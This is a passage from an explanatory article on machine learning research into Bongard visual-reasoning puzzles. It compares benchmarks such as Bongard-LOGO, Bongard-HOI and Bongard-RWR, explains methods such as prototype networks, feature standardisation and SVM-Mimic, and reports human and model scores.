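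A better test is to train a network on one kind of object and test it on another. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) did this with random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. It compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. When trained from scratch on squiggles, both networks did no better than chance on new squiggles.

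The results were very different when the vision transformer had first learned to match photographs with their captions, a method called CLIP. After further training on squiggles, it averaged 97.8% on the other three kinds of object. When the further training used photographs, it scored 100% on new photographs but only 50% on squiggles, probably because it had learned to compare colours and textures instead of outlines. ResNet-50, also trained with CLIP and then on squiggles, averaged 83.9% on the other kinds.

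These results are good evidence that a network can learn a fairly general idea of sameness. They are not entirely reliable, since one in five training runs of the best vision transformer did much worse than the others. The networks also trained on 6,400 images of a single relation that was chosen in advance, whereas a Bongard solver has to work out from the puzzle which relation matters.

When large models can match images either by the objects in them or by the relation between the objects, they don't always choose the relation. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested this in vision-language models in *Matching Object or Relation?*. Larger and more capable models chose the relation more often. Models also chose it more often when scenes had more objects or when the individual objects didn't vary randomly. In the models the researchers could inspect, earlier layers grouped images by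 the appearance of the objects and later layers by relation.

For CNNs, the training method seems to matter as well as the amount of training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) tested CNN designs that, with ordinary training, learn to tell same from different but generalise poorly to new versions of the task. With meta-learning, the same designs generalised, so their earlier failures can't have been due to the convolutional design alone.

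## Does training on thousands of similar puzzles teach the skill?

Meta-learning needs thousands of puzzles, and Bongard drew only a hundred. In 2020, Nie and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles and published 12,000 of them as Bongard-LOGO. In each puzzle, the six support images on the left fit a concept and the six on the right do not. The solver has to decide whether each of two query images, one belonging to each side, fits the concept.

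### Shapes made from drawing commands

The name comes from LOGO, a programming language in which commands steer a "turtle" across the page and the turtle's trail becomes the drawing. Every shape in Bongard-LOGO has an action program, which is the list of commands that draws it. The code library that Nie and colleagues released includes this action program for a rectangle:

| Command | Line style | Length | Turn afterwards |
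|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | 0.430 | 0.250 |
| Second | Row of circles | 0.816 | 0.250 |
| Third | Ordinary | 0.430 | 0.250 |
| Fourth | Ordinary | 0.816 | 0.250 |

The first command in the code, "line_normal_0.430-0.250", draws an ordinary line of length 0.430 and then turns the turtle. Turns are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.500 means straight on and 0.250 means 90 degrees to the right. The second command draws one of the longer sides as a row of small circles. After four sides and four right turns, the turtle is back where it started. Lines can also be zigzags, rows of small squares or rows of small triangles. The only other kind of command draws an arc, and four quarter-circle arcs with no turns between them make a circle.

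The generator picks each shape's position, direction and scale at random, so no rule can depend on them. This excludes rules about size, as in BP#2, and orientation, as in BP#19. One reviewer of Nie and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, pointed out that the collection is in some ways more limited than Bongard's own. For example, it has no filled-in shapes.

### Three kinds of concept

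In the 3,600 **free-form** puzzles, the concept is a random action program. The left-hand images all contain the same shape, or the same pair of shapes, at different sizes and angles. The generator makes similar-looking shapes for the right-hand side by changing one command, for instance from a straight line to a zigzag. Each shape has two to nine strokes, and most don't look like anything we have a name for.

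The 4,000 **basic** puzzles use 627 human-designed shapes. The concept in each is one of these shapes or a pair of them, such as a fan and a trapezoid. The style of the lines doesn't matter here, so a trapezoid with zigzag sides is still a trapezoid.

The 4,400 **abstract** puzzles use the same 627 shapes, but each concept is an attribute that many shapes share. There are 25 attributes, including "convex", "symmetric" and "necked", and a concept can combine two of them. Nie and colleagues made 20 puzzles for each abstract concept because these concepts are harder to learn, but only one for each free-form or basic concept.

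Nothing in the images labels a puzzle as free-form, basic or abstract, so a solver that finds a zigzag has to check the other images to tell whether it matters. A zigzag in the same place in every left-hand image is probably part of the concept, but if the line styles vary from image to image, the solver should ignore them.

### What the four test sets hold back

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 puzzles for training, 900 for validation (checking progress during development) and 1,800 for testing. They divided the test puzzles into four sets, each with something the training puzzles lacked.

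| Test set | Puzzles | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 600 | Shapes one command longer than any in training |
| Basic | 480 | Pairs of shapes that were never a concept in training |
| New combinations | 400 | 20 new pairs of attributes, each familiar on its own |
| Held-out attribute | 320 | "Has eight straight lines", alone or with another attribute |

The free-form set tests whether a network can extrapolate, for example from training shapes with up to eight strokes to shapes with nine. The basic and new-combination sets test whether it can combine familiar parts in new ways. The last set is meant to test whether it can discover an attribute it never needed in training.

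### How a network chooses a side

All eight methods that Nie and colleagues compared use the same 15-layer CNN design, and most use it to turn each image into a feature vector of 128 numbers. The methods differ mainly in how they get from these vectors to an answer.

A prototype network, or ProtoNet, has the simplest procedure. It averages the feature vectors of the support images on each side, then assigns the query image to the side with the nearer average. Here is an example with only two features and three support images per side:

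| | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| First image | (8, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Second image | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Third image | (7, 5) | (3, 6) |
| **Average** | **(7, 3)** | **(3, 4)** |

Suppose the CNN turns the query image into (6, 7). Its squared distance from the left average is (6 − 7)² + (7 − 3)² = 17, and its squared distance from the right average is (6 − 3)² + (7 − 4)² = 18. The left average is nearer, so the network assigns the query to the left side.

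Training also requires a measure of the network's confidence, so the network gives the left side a probability of *e*⁻¹⁷ / (*e*⁻¹⁷ + *e*⁻¹⁸), or about 73%. If the query image belongs on the left, the training algorithm adjusts the CNN's weights to raise this probability, then goes on to other puzzles. During testing, the weights stay fixed and only the averages change from one puzzle to the next.

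Choosing the nearer average is equivalent to comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. In the example, the query image goes on the left whenever eight times its first feature minus twice its second is more than 33. This rule defines a flat boundary in the learned feature space, and each puzzle has its own boundary.

The example also shows how an irrelevant feature can mislead the network. The first feature separates the two sides perfectly and the second has nothing to do with the rule, but both count towards the distance. If the query image had been (6, 8), the squared distances would have been 26 and 25, and the network would have chosen the right-hand side. The CNN can reduce this problem by learning to leave out irrelevant details, but it can't leave out line style altogether because the free-form puzzles depend on it.

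Most of the other methods also adapt to the support images in some way:

- **Meta-Baseline** also chooses the nearest average. Nie and colleagues trained one version from scratch. In the other, the CNN first learned from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same image, a technique called MoCo.
- **MetaOptNet** fits a flat boundary to the support images, with as wide a gap as possible between the two sides.
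- **ANIL** adjusts only the last layer of the network to the support images.
- **SNAIL** takes the labelled images as a sequence and learns which of them to refer back to when it reaches the query.
- **WReN** was designed for Raven's matrices, an IQ test in which people choose the missing picture in a grid. It compares images two at a time, including the query image with each support image, and combines the results.
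- **The plain CNN** receives the query image stacked with the six images from one side, then stacked with the six from the other.

WReN and the plain CNN are not meta-learning methods. They treat each puzzle as one large input with a yes-or-no answer.

### The results in 2020

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs for each network. Guessing would score 50%.

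| Solver | Free-form | Basic | New combinations | Held-out attribute | Training puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | **65.4** | 73.3 |
| Meta-Baseline, from scratch | **66.3** | **73.3** | 63.5 | 63.9 | 75.4 |
| Meta-Baseline, MoCo | 65.9 | 72.2 | **63.9** | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| MetaOptNet | 60.3 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| ANIL | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
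| SNAIL | 56.3 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 59.2 |
| WReN | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 78.7 |
| Plain CNN | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| Careful people | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 (both sets) | 90.7 (both sets) | – |
| Less careful people | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 (both sets) | 71.0 (both sets) | – |

The best networks clearly learned something, but less than their scores might suggest. A solver that could classify a third of the query images and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 67%, roughly the best network's score on the free-form set. To match the best score on the basic set, it would need to classify a little under half of the images without guessing. The differences between the leading methods are too small to matter much, because the held-out set has only 640 query images and chance alone could easily move a score by two points.

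The weaker networks failed in different ways. SNAIL got only 59.2% on the puzzles it trained on, so it had not learned those. WReN scored 78.7% in training but between 50% and 54% in testing. It had evidently learned answers to particular training puzzles and almost nothing that applied to new ones.

Nie and colleagues concluded that meta-learning is crucial for generalising to new concepts, since most of the meta-learning methods outperformed the other two methods. Another of their experiments makes this less certain. They trained the same methods on 12,000 new puzzles, all free-form. WReN did best, with 96.4% in training and 74.5% in testing, while the best meta-learning method got 72.5% in testing. WReN's score varied a lot between runs, so its lead may not be real, but the same design had scored at chance on free-form puzzles when trained on the mixed set. The plain CNN stayed at 49.8%.

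The researchers had expected the scores to rise, because a network trained only on free-form puzzles never has to distinguish puzzles where line style matters from those where it doesn't. But such a network also trains on more than three times as many free-form puzzles. The experiment changed both things, so it doesn't show which one helped.

Two of the reviewers wondered whether CNNs could cope with such fine line drawings. To check, Nie and colleagues trained the same CNN design to recognise convex shapes, using 14,000 examples and 14,000 counterexamples. It classified 97.0% of new drawings correctly, and a second CNN did equally well at recognising shapes with two parts. The low scores on the puzzles therefore can't be due to the drawings alone. Solving a puzzle is a very different task from this training, because the solver has to work out from only twelve drawings that convexity, for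 example, is what matters.

### Training on the action programs

Nie and colleagues also tried replacing the MoCo stage with one that trains the network to write out the action program for each image. Meta-Baseline then scored 68.2% on free-form puzzles, 75.7% on basic ones, 67.4% on new combinations and 71.5% on the held-out attribute. All four scores are higher than the best in the table.

The largest gain over the MoCo version was 6.8 points, on the held-out attribute. This is probably because a straight side corresponds to a line command whether it is drawn as a plain line or as a row of triangles, which makes "eight straight lines" easier to recognise. NVIDIA's blog post about the project, *Building a Benchmark for Human-Level Concept Learning and Reasoning*, presents the improvement as evidence for neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as these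 commands.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because this network also received the correct action program for every training image. Those programs exist only because a computer generated the drawings. Bongard drew his own puzzles by hand, so nobody has action programs for them.

### How reliable are the human scores?

Twelve people took part in the human study, each solving 20 puzzles from each test set. Nie and colleagues first gave them instructions describing the kinds of puzzle and how to solve them, which participants usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to take in. The researchers then split the participants into two groups of six by how long they had spent on the instructions and the puzzles. They called those who had followed the instructions carefully "experts" and those who had skimmed or ignored them "amateurs".

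Neither group had any special expertise that we know of, and the researchers divided the participants only after seeing how long they took. Reporting the more careful half separately makes human performance look better, though excluding people who ignore the instructions is reasonable. All twelve people together averaged about 90% on free-form puzzles, 95% on basic ones and 81% on abstract ones.

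Both groups of people still did much better than the 2020 networks on the free-form and basic puzzles, but the comparison is less clear on the abstract puzzles. The less careful group averaged 71.0% on these, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so one or two of its six members may well have done no better than ProtoNet. The two abstract sets also share one human score, because Nie and colleagues thought people would approach both in the same way.

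The instructions also gave people an advantage. People could read about the kinds of concept, while a network had to learn from examples that, for instance, size never matters. But people didn't need 9,300 practice puzzles. One reviewer thought that whether these concepts can be learned from such simple drawings might be the wrong question, since human perception develops through much richer visual experience.

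### How new were the test concepts?

Nie and colleagues chose "has eight straight lines" as the held-out attribute because they thought it would be the easiest to extrapolate to. The training puzzles included similar attributes with other numbers of lines, so a network might solve some of the held-out puzzles by roughly estimating how many sides a shape has, without learning anything new.

The scores support this. All eight networks did slightly better on the held-out attribute than on new combinations of familiar attributes, which would be surprising if the held-out attribute were truly new to them. An attribute unlike any in training, such as convexity, might have been much harder. One reviewer suggested holding out other attributes in turn, and asked why the free-form test shapes were only one command longer than those in training. Nie and colleagues replied that even one extra command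 was difficult for the methods of the time.

The free-form puzzles require very little abstraction, because each concept is one particular shape or pair of shapes. A solver only has to compare images carefully enough to decide whether the query contains the same thing. In BP#6, by contrast, the triangles look different from one another, and the solver has to find what they have in common.

Because Bongard-LOGO uses the classification form, a network can also answer correctly by using an accidental regularity, for instance if the convex shapes in a puzzle happen to have fewer corners. The varied shapes in the abstract puzzles make this less common but don't prevent it entirely.

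The 2020 scores are also better evidence about those particular networks than about neural networks in general. One reviewer advised taking them "with a grain of salt", because researchers who introduce a new test have little reason to look for networks that would do well on it. Another noted that the puzzles require a network to recognise shapes at any angle, and that Nie and colleagues tried none of the CNNs designed for this. Later networks have scored much higher, between 75.8% and 97.9% on the four test sets in *Triple-CFN* (2024).

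But a high score on Bongard-LOGO doesn't guarantee that a network can solve other Bongard problems. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas, 2023) took networks trained on Bongard-LOGO and tested them on about 200 of the classic puzzles, without further training. The best network averaged 75.3% on Bongard-LOGO, but all of them scored between 57% and 61% on the classic puzzles.

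### A larger training set in 2026

More training puzzles and a wider range of rules might improve generalisation. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) generated 86,000 training puzzles and used them to train four small vision-language models. The puzzles draw on 62 basic rules, such as "there are more outlined objects than filled ones" and "the largest object contains the smallest". Unlike Bongard-LOGO, the puzzles include rules about size and relative position.

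The models had to choose the correct rule from a list and, separately, state it in their own words. One test set used new drawings of rules from the training puzzles, and the other used 24 pairs of rules that never appeared together in training, much like the new-combination set in Bongard-LOGO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Choosing a familiar rule, before → after training | Choosing a new combination, before → after training | Stating a familiar rule, after training | Stating a new combination, after training |
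|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP | 64 → 85 | 38 → 66 | 25 | 16 |
| InternVL3.5 | 33 → 80 | 35 → 67 | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 42 → 87 | 63 → 59 | 38 | 2 |
| Show-o2 | 25 → 82 | 25 → 42 | 23 | 1 |

All four models became much better at choosing familiar rules, but the gains carried over unevenly to new combinations. UniLIP and InternVL3.5 improved by around 30 points on new combinations. After training, Qwen3-VL had the highest score on familiar rules but did slightly worse than before on new combinations. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which had no training on these puzzles, chose the right combination 84% of the time, more often than any of the four.

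Stating the rule was much harder, even though the training included practice at this. Three of the four models almost never stated the rule correctly for a new combination, and GPT-6-Sol did so only 5% of the time. This may be partly because a new combination has two conditions. A model that identifies only one of them can often still pick the right option from the list, but the rule it states will be incomplete.

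## Does it help to compare all the images at once?

Most of the networks that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 turn each image into numbers separately. Raghuraman and colleagues argue that this makes them much less accurate, because a concept often becomes clear only when the solver compares several images from both sides. In one of their examples, the photographs on the left show people reading from laptops, and those on the right show people doing other things with laptops. A person soon ignores the laptops because all twelve images contain one. A network that encodes each photograph separately can't use this fact, so the laptop may dominate its description of the photograph.

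The first version of *Cross-Image Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (2023) suggests why researchers missed this. In most few-shot tests, the support images all show the new category, and the counterexamples come from categories the network already knows. The right-hand images in a Bongard problem provide more information, because the designer chose them to exclude particular rules.

Giving a network several images at once isn't enough, though. The plain CNN of 2020 received the query image stacked with six others and did little better than guessing. In *Neural Prediction Errors as a Unified Cue for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that designs that merge the images in the first layer capture only low-level relations between them. Like Raghuraman and colleagues, they encode each image separately and then compare the encodings.

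### Standardising the features

For the Bongard-LOGO drawings, Raghuraman and colleagues first trained a 15-layer CNN to give the left-hand images of a puzzle similar feature vectors. If *a* and *b* are the vectors of two left-hand images, the training reduces

−log [ exp(*s*(*a*,*b*)/0.1) / ( exp(*s*(*a*,*b*)/0.1) + Σ exp(*s*(*a*,*n*)/0.1) ) ]

where *s* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the sum runs over the right-hand images *n*. This quantity is small when *a* is much more similar to *b* than to any right-hand image.

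The next step needs no training. For each feature, the program calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over all the support images in the puzzle, then replaces every value *f* with

*f*′ = (*f* − μ) / σ

The query image gets the same treatment but doesn't count towards μ and σ. Suppose that three of the features measure laptops, reading and brightness:

| Feature | Left images | Right images | μ | σ | Left, standardised | Right, standardised |
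|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | All 9 | All 9 | 9 | 0 | All 0 | All 0 |
| Reading | All 0.6 | All 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | All +1 | All −1 |
| Brightness | Three 3s, three 7s | Three 3s, three 7s | 5 | 2 | Three −1s, three +1s | Three −1s, three +1s |

The laptop feature becomes zero because it is the same in every image. (In practice, a program adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The difference in reading grows from 0.2 to 2. The difference between a dark and a bright photograph was twenty times as large as the difference in reading before standardisation, and the two are equal afterwards.

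However, standardising doesn't remove the influence of brightness. The calculation ignores which side each image is on, so it can't distinguish a feature that follows the rule from one that varies for some other reason. It can even cause errors. In the earlier example, the prototype network correctly placed the query (6, 7) on the left. The useful feature had the larger spread, so standardising reduces its influence, and the query ends up nearer the right-hand average than the left-hand one.

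A feature that has one value on the left and another on the right adds 4 to the squared distance between the two standardised averages. An unrelated feature adds 4/11 on average, so eleven of them together add as much, on average, as the feature that matters. Standardisation therefore works best when many features vary with the rule, and how many do depends on how the encoder was trained.

### Before and after

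Raghuraman and colleagues tried this with three simple classifiers. The first chooses the side with the nearer average, as a prototype network does. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), fits a flat boundary with the widest possible gap between the sides. The third chooses the side most common among the query's nearest neighbours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after standardisation.

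| Classifier | Bongard-LOGO | Photographs | Classic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average | 67.1 → 73.0 | 68.9 → 71.1 | 57.5 → 57.8 |
| SVM | 69.2 → 74.0 | 69.6 → 71.0 | 60.1 → 61.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 → 74.2 | 63.4 → 69.4 | 56.8 → 58.1 |

The photographs come from *Bongard-HOI* (2022), a set of puzzles about what people are doing with objects. For these, the researchers used CLIP's image encoder without further training.

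On Bongard-LOGO, all three standardised classifiers beat the 70.7% average of the 2020 network trained on action programs, even though they didn't use the programs. Standardisation added 8 to 16 points on the basic test set but only 2 to 5 on new combinations of attributes.

Another experiment on the photographs makes it less clear that context explains the improvement. The researchers also standardised with the mean and spread of the whole training set, an adjustment that is the same in every puzzle and so contains no information about the other images in the current one.

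| Classifier | No standardisation | Using the training set | Using the support images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average | 68.9 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| SVM | 69.6 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4 | 65.9 | 69.4 |

The nearest-average classifier made about half of its gain without any context, and the SVM made all of its gain without it. Only the nearest-neighbour classifier did much better with the puzzle's own images. The researchers made this comparison only on photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the larger gain on Bongard-LOGO is due to context.

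### Learning to imitate a classifier

An ordinary SVM is trained from scratch on each puzzle, with only twelve examples. SVM-Mimic, the best method in the paper, also applies what it has learned from other puzzles. It uses a transformer, a type of network in which the representation of each input can depend on all the others.

During training, the program fits an ordinary SVM to all fourteen images, including the two query images. The transformer receives the standardised vectors of only some of the support images, at least two from each side, with a marker for the side. It must then output the boundary that the SVM found. If *h* is the SVM's boundary, written as a list of coefficients, and *ĥ* is the transformer's, training reduces

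1 − (*ĥ* · *h*) / (|*ĥ*| |*h*|)

which is zero when the two lists are proportional. The transformer has less information than the SVM it imitates, so it has to learn from thousands of puzzles how to make up for the missing images. In the test there is no SVM to imitate. The transformer receives the twelve support images and produces a boundary, which then classifies the query.

The photograph dataset contains mistakes, so the researchers also swapped the labels of one image from each side in a quarter of the training batches. Training with swapped labels and missing images made SVM-Mimic more robust than an ordinary SVM to wrong labels and to having fewer support images.

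SVM-Mimic scored 75.3% on Bongard-LOGO and 72.5% on the photographs, both about 1.4 points above the standardised SVM. A version that imitates the two averages instead of the boundary scored 73.6% and 71.9%. The best result on the photographs was 76.4%, after the researchers also adjusted CLIP's encoder to the task. Adjusting the encoder without their methods gave 74.4%, and people scored 91.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 65.0% on Bongard-LOGO when given the same labelled images in a prompt.

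### Later networks trained on Bongard-LOGO

PredRNet, the network by Yang and colleagues, uses the six left-hand images to predict the features of a seventh image that would belong with them. It then subtracts this prediction from the query's features to get a prediction error. Two more rounds refine the comparison, and a final stage turns the result into a score. The network does the same with the right-hand images and assigns the query to the side with the higher score.

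The 2025 paper adds a version that can be trained without labelled query images. This version creates training examples by swapping one image between the two sides. Training makes the prediction error small for the original sets of six images and large for the mixed sets.

Song and Yuan tried several ways to model the left-hand images as samples from a probability distribution. Their first, SBSD, trains a CNN to make the distributions of the two sides as different as possible. They blamed its limited success on having so few images per puzzle. In their next attempt, PMoC, a transformer estimated a bell curve for each feature from the six left-hand images. The log-probability of a new value *z* is then

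−(*z* − μ)² / 2σ² − log σ − ½ log 2π

The first term contains the same ratio as standardisation, (*z* − μ)/σ, but here μ and σ describe only the left-hand side. This version also did poorly. Song and Yuan suspected that the features don't follow a single bell curve and that the formula is hard to train with.

The final version of PMoC drops the bell curve. A transformer takes the codes of the six left-hand images and one candidate, and directly outputs the probability that the candidate belongs with them. Training pushes this probability towards one for the left-hand query and towards zero for the right-hand query and the six right-hand support images.

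The table compares these networks on the four test sets of Bongard-LOGO. The ResNet-18 is a CNN that Song and Yuan trained as a baseline for *Triple-CFN*.

| Solver | Free-form | Basic | New combinations | Held-out attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredRNet (2023 version) | 74.6 | 75.2 | 71.1 | 68.4 |
| SVM-Mimic | 73.3 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| SBSD | 75.2 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.1 | 97.9 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
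| ResNet-18, trained separately for each set | **97.9** | **99.0** | 75.0 | 72.8 |
| PMoC | 90.6 | 97.7 | 77.3 | 76.0 |
| PMoC, modified transformer and extra training images | 96.3 | 98.3 | **79.5** | **76.6** |
| Careful people | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 (both sets) | 90.7 (both sets) |
| Less careful people | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 (both sets) | 71.0 (both sets) |

The best networks now match careful people on free-form and basic puzzles. On the two abstract sets, they do better than the less careful group but remain more than ten points behind the careful one. The modified PMoC got 98.7% on its training puzzles, so it learned those much better than it learned to handle new abstract concepts. Adding rotated and mirrored copies of existing puzzles to its training data raised its free-form score from 91.4% to 96.3%, but raised its score on the held-out attribute by only 0.3 points.

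### Was missing context really the problem?

The ResNet-18 encodes each image separately and compares the codes by their direction. Raghuraman and colleagues warn against this approach, yet the ResNet-18 beats SVM-Mimic on all four test sets. The two teams trained their CNNs with almost the same loss function. Raghuraman and colleagues left Song and Yuan's networks out of their comparison because those use larger CNNs, but the ResNet-18's higher scores still show that a network can do well on Bongard-LOGO without adjusting its features to each puzzle.

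PMoC doesn't use the right-hand images when it scores a query. It can probably manage without them because it has trained on thousands of puzzles from the same generator. Size never matters in Bongard-LOGO, for example, so a trained solver can ignore differences in size among the six drawings. A solver without this experience needs the right-hand images more. The six triangles in BP#6 also fit the rule "a shape with straight sides", and only the quadrilaterals on the right exclude it.

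The results of separate training are better evidence that context matters. When the ResNet-18 trained only on free-form puzzles, its score on new ones rose from 88.1% to 97.9%. A network that encodes each image separately can't determine whether a zigzag line matters, so with mixed puzzles its encoding has to be a compromise. Nie and colleagues had also found that networks did better with free-form puzzles alone, but they had used more of them. Here the network trained on fewer, so extra training can't explain the improvement.

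Song and Yuan concluded that a solver should work out the concept first and use it to select features. Their Cross-Feature Network has one CNN for concepts and another for features, and combines their outputs. In its basic form, however, it extracts both from the same single image, so it gets no context from the other images.

Song and Yuan (2024), in *D4C*, found another weakness in a related network for Raven's matrices, the IQ test with a missing picture. When they gave the network twenty matrices that all followed the same rules, its representations of the concepts matched within each matrix but not between matrices. They blame poor counterexamples in training, and suggest using images from other puzzles or generating harder counterexamples.

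Standardisation literally meets Linhares's demand that the description of an image should depend on its context, since the same drawing gets different numbers in different puzzles. But it can only rescale features the encoder has already computed. SVM-Mimic has the same limit, because its transformer computes a boundary from existing features and can't extract new ones from the image.

A network's answer about an image can depend on the other images in the puzzle even if its description of that image doesn't. *Bongard-HOI* contains a photograph that belongs on the right when the concept is "drink with cup" and on the left when it is "hold but not drink with cup". Even an ordinary prototype network can give both answers, because the photograph's features stay the same but the averages it compares them with change from puzzle to puzzle.

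### Do the gains carry over to the classic puzzles?

For the classic puzzles, Raghuraman and colleagues used the encoders they had trained on Bongard-LOGO. They held out one image from each side as queries and repeated this for all 36 pairs.

Standardisation raised the scores by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, compared with 5 to 10 on Bongard-LOGO. SVM-Mimic got 60.8%, slightly less than the standardised SVM, so what its transformer learned from the training puzzles didn't help here. The paper calls this "strong performance", but a solver could get 61% by classifying 22% of the images correctly and guessing the rest at random. Kharagorgiev's program from 2018 would have scored about 58% on a similar collection if it had guessed whenever it had no answer.

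The encoder is probably a large part of the problem. Because size never matters in Bongard-LOGO, training pushes the CNN towards giving large and small copies of a shape the same features. This prepares it poorly for a rule about size, as in BP#2, and standardisation can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. Song and Yuan tested PMoC only on Bongard-LOGO, so its higher scores there don't show whether it would do better on the classic puzzles.

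An encoder trained on ordinary images is less likely to discard size. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They used the training puzzles only to choose which layer's features to use, not to train the model. With the nearest-average method and no standardisation, DINOv3 scored 64.2% on Bongard-LOGO, two points below the prototype network that had trained on 9,300 of the puzzles. Raw pixels and an untrained network of the same design stayed close to chance, so the useful features must have come from DINOv3's general training.

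## Are puzzles made of photographs easier?

Large vision models learn mostly from photographs, so a model might fail on Bongard's puzzles only because line drawings are unfamiliar. Since 2022, researchers have built several sets of Bongard problems from photographs. But many of these puzzles also have a different kind of rule, such as the everyday activity "riding a bicycle", while Bongard's rules are mostly geometric. To find out whether the images or the rules explain any difference in performance, researchers also need photographic puzzles that keep Bongard's rules.

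### People and objects

In one puzzle from Bongard-HOI (human-object interaction), everyone on the left is riding a bicycle. The photographs on the right also contain a person and a bicycle, but the person is doing something else with it, so recognising the bicycle isn't enough to solve the puzzle.

*Bongard-HOI* contains about 53,000 puzzles covering 242 concepts. It takes its photographs from an existing collection with labels for 80 kinds of object and 117 actions, and crops each one around a single interaction. Four test sets vary whether the action and the object appeared in training. For example, a network might train on people sitting on beds and then have to recognise people sitting on benches. In the hardest set, both the action and the object are new, as in "shear sheep".

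The puzzles use the classification form. In 2022, the best few-shot method scored 55.8%, little better than guessing, while people scored 91.4%. The designers also tested a network trained on all the interactions, including those in the test sets, and it still scored only 62.5%. None of the concepts were new to this network, so many of its mistakes probably came from misidentifying actions in the photographs.

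The human score leaves out 2.5% of the test puzzles, which the designers discarded because all three testers put the query image on the wrong side. Counting these as failures would lower the human score only to about 89%.

### Concepts from captions

For *Bongard-OpenWorld*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) wanted concepts that don't all pair an action with an object. They took common combinations of words from about three million captions of web images. They also collected harder concepts from annotators. Some of these, such as "a building in US capital", require general knowledge. The result was 1,010 puzzles, each with its own concept.

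One of these concepts is "animals are running". To make the puzzles harder, the researchers had ChatGPT write, for each concept, ten sentences that added distracting details and ten that matched only part of the concept. Annotators then searched the web for photographs to fit the sentences. A right-hand photograph might therefore show animals standing still.

The researchers also chose unusual query images. For the left side, they took the candidate photograph whose CLIP features were farthest from the average of the left-hand images, and they chose the right-hand query similarly. This makes the test especially hard for methods that compare CLIP features. The best few-shot network scored 64% and people scored 91%.

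### The same rules as drawings and as photographs

*Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2024) tests models on Bongard's own rules, shown in photographs. Its set, Bongard-RWR (for "real-world representations"), has 60 puzzles based on the original hundred. BP#87, for example, contrasts four parts with five. In the new version, the photographs on the left include four slices of orange, four pineapples and a four-leaf clover.

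The researchers first tried to automate the work by having GPT-4o suggest everyday versions of each rule and check photographs from an online library. This produced only 12 of the final puzzles without further help. The researchers replaced some of the photographs by hand in another 24 puzzles and made the remaining 24 themselves, including seven for which they arranged objects and took the pictures.

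They then gave eight VLMs the original hundred drawn puzzles, 100 puzzles each from Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, and all 60 from Bongard-RWR. The main task was to state the rule in words. Four commercial models judged the answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it. For one set of GPT-4o's answers to the drawn puzzles, the researchers checked every answer that any judge had accepted, and disagreed with the final verdict only once.

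In the simplest of several setups, a model received one picture of the whole puzzle. In another, it described each image in a separate conversation and then looked for the rule using only the twelve descriptions. Easier tasks included choosing the rule from a list and assigning two query images, one from each side, to the correct sides. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Original drawings | Bongard-RWR | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld |
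|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule from the whole puzzle | 17 | 8 | 35 | 40 |
| Stating the rule from twelve descriptions | 21 | 22 | 45 | 57 |
| Choosing among 16 rules | 70 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| Placing both query images | 75 | 43 | 99 | 96 |
| Judging whether a given rule is right | 83 | 68 | 87 | 90 |

The scores for choosing a rule come from InternVL2.5, a large open model. The scores for judging a rule are GPT-4o's average over right and wrong rules. The other rows give the best score among the eight models on each set.

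The last three columns all show results for photographs, but the models did much worse on Bongard-RWR than on the other two sets, so the kind of rule evidently matters a great deal. When the same rules appeared in photographs instead of drawings, the models did clearly worse on four of the five tasks and about equally well on the other. This suggests that unfamiliar drawings are not the main obstacle. Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the poor results on the drawings come from a general weakness in abstract reasoning.

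The table understates the difference between drawings and photographs, because the 60 puzzles in Bongard-RWR come from the easier part of the original hundred. In the counts below, a puzzle is solved if at least one model solved it by at least one method. Małkiński and colleagues list 22 puzzles that the models solved only as drawings and four that they solved only as photographs. The models solved 22 photographic puzzles in total (the paper also gives this total as 23), so they must have solved 18 puzzles in both versions. They therefore solved 40 of the 60 as drawings, compared with 22 as photographs. Of the 40 original puzzles that have no photographic version, they solved only 13.

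Three of the four exceptions had changed in the translation to photographs. In the original BP#98, for instance, the shapes are hard to make out against a hatched background, and the photographs have no hatching.

### Why might the photographs be harder?

Contamination could account for some of the difference, because the photographic versions of the puzzles were new.

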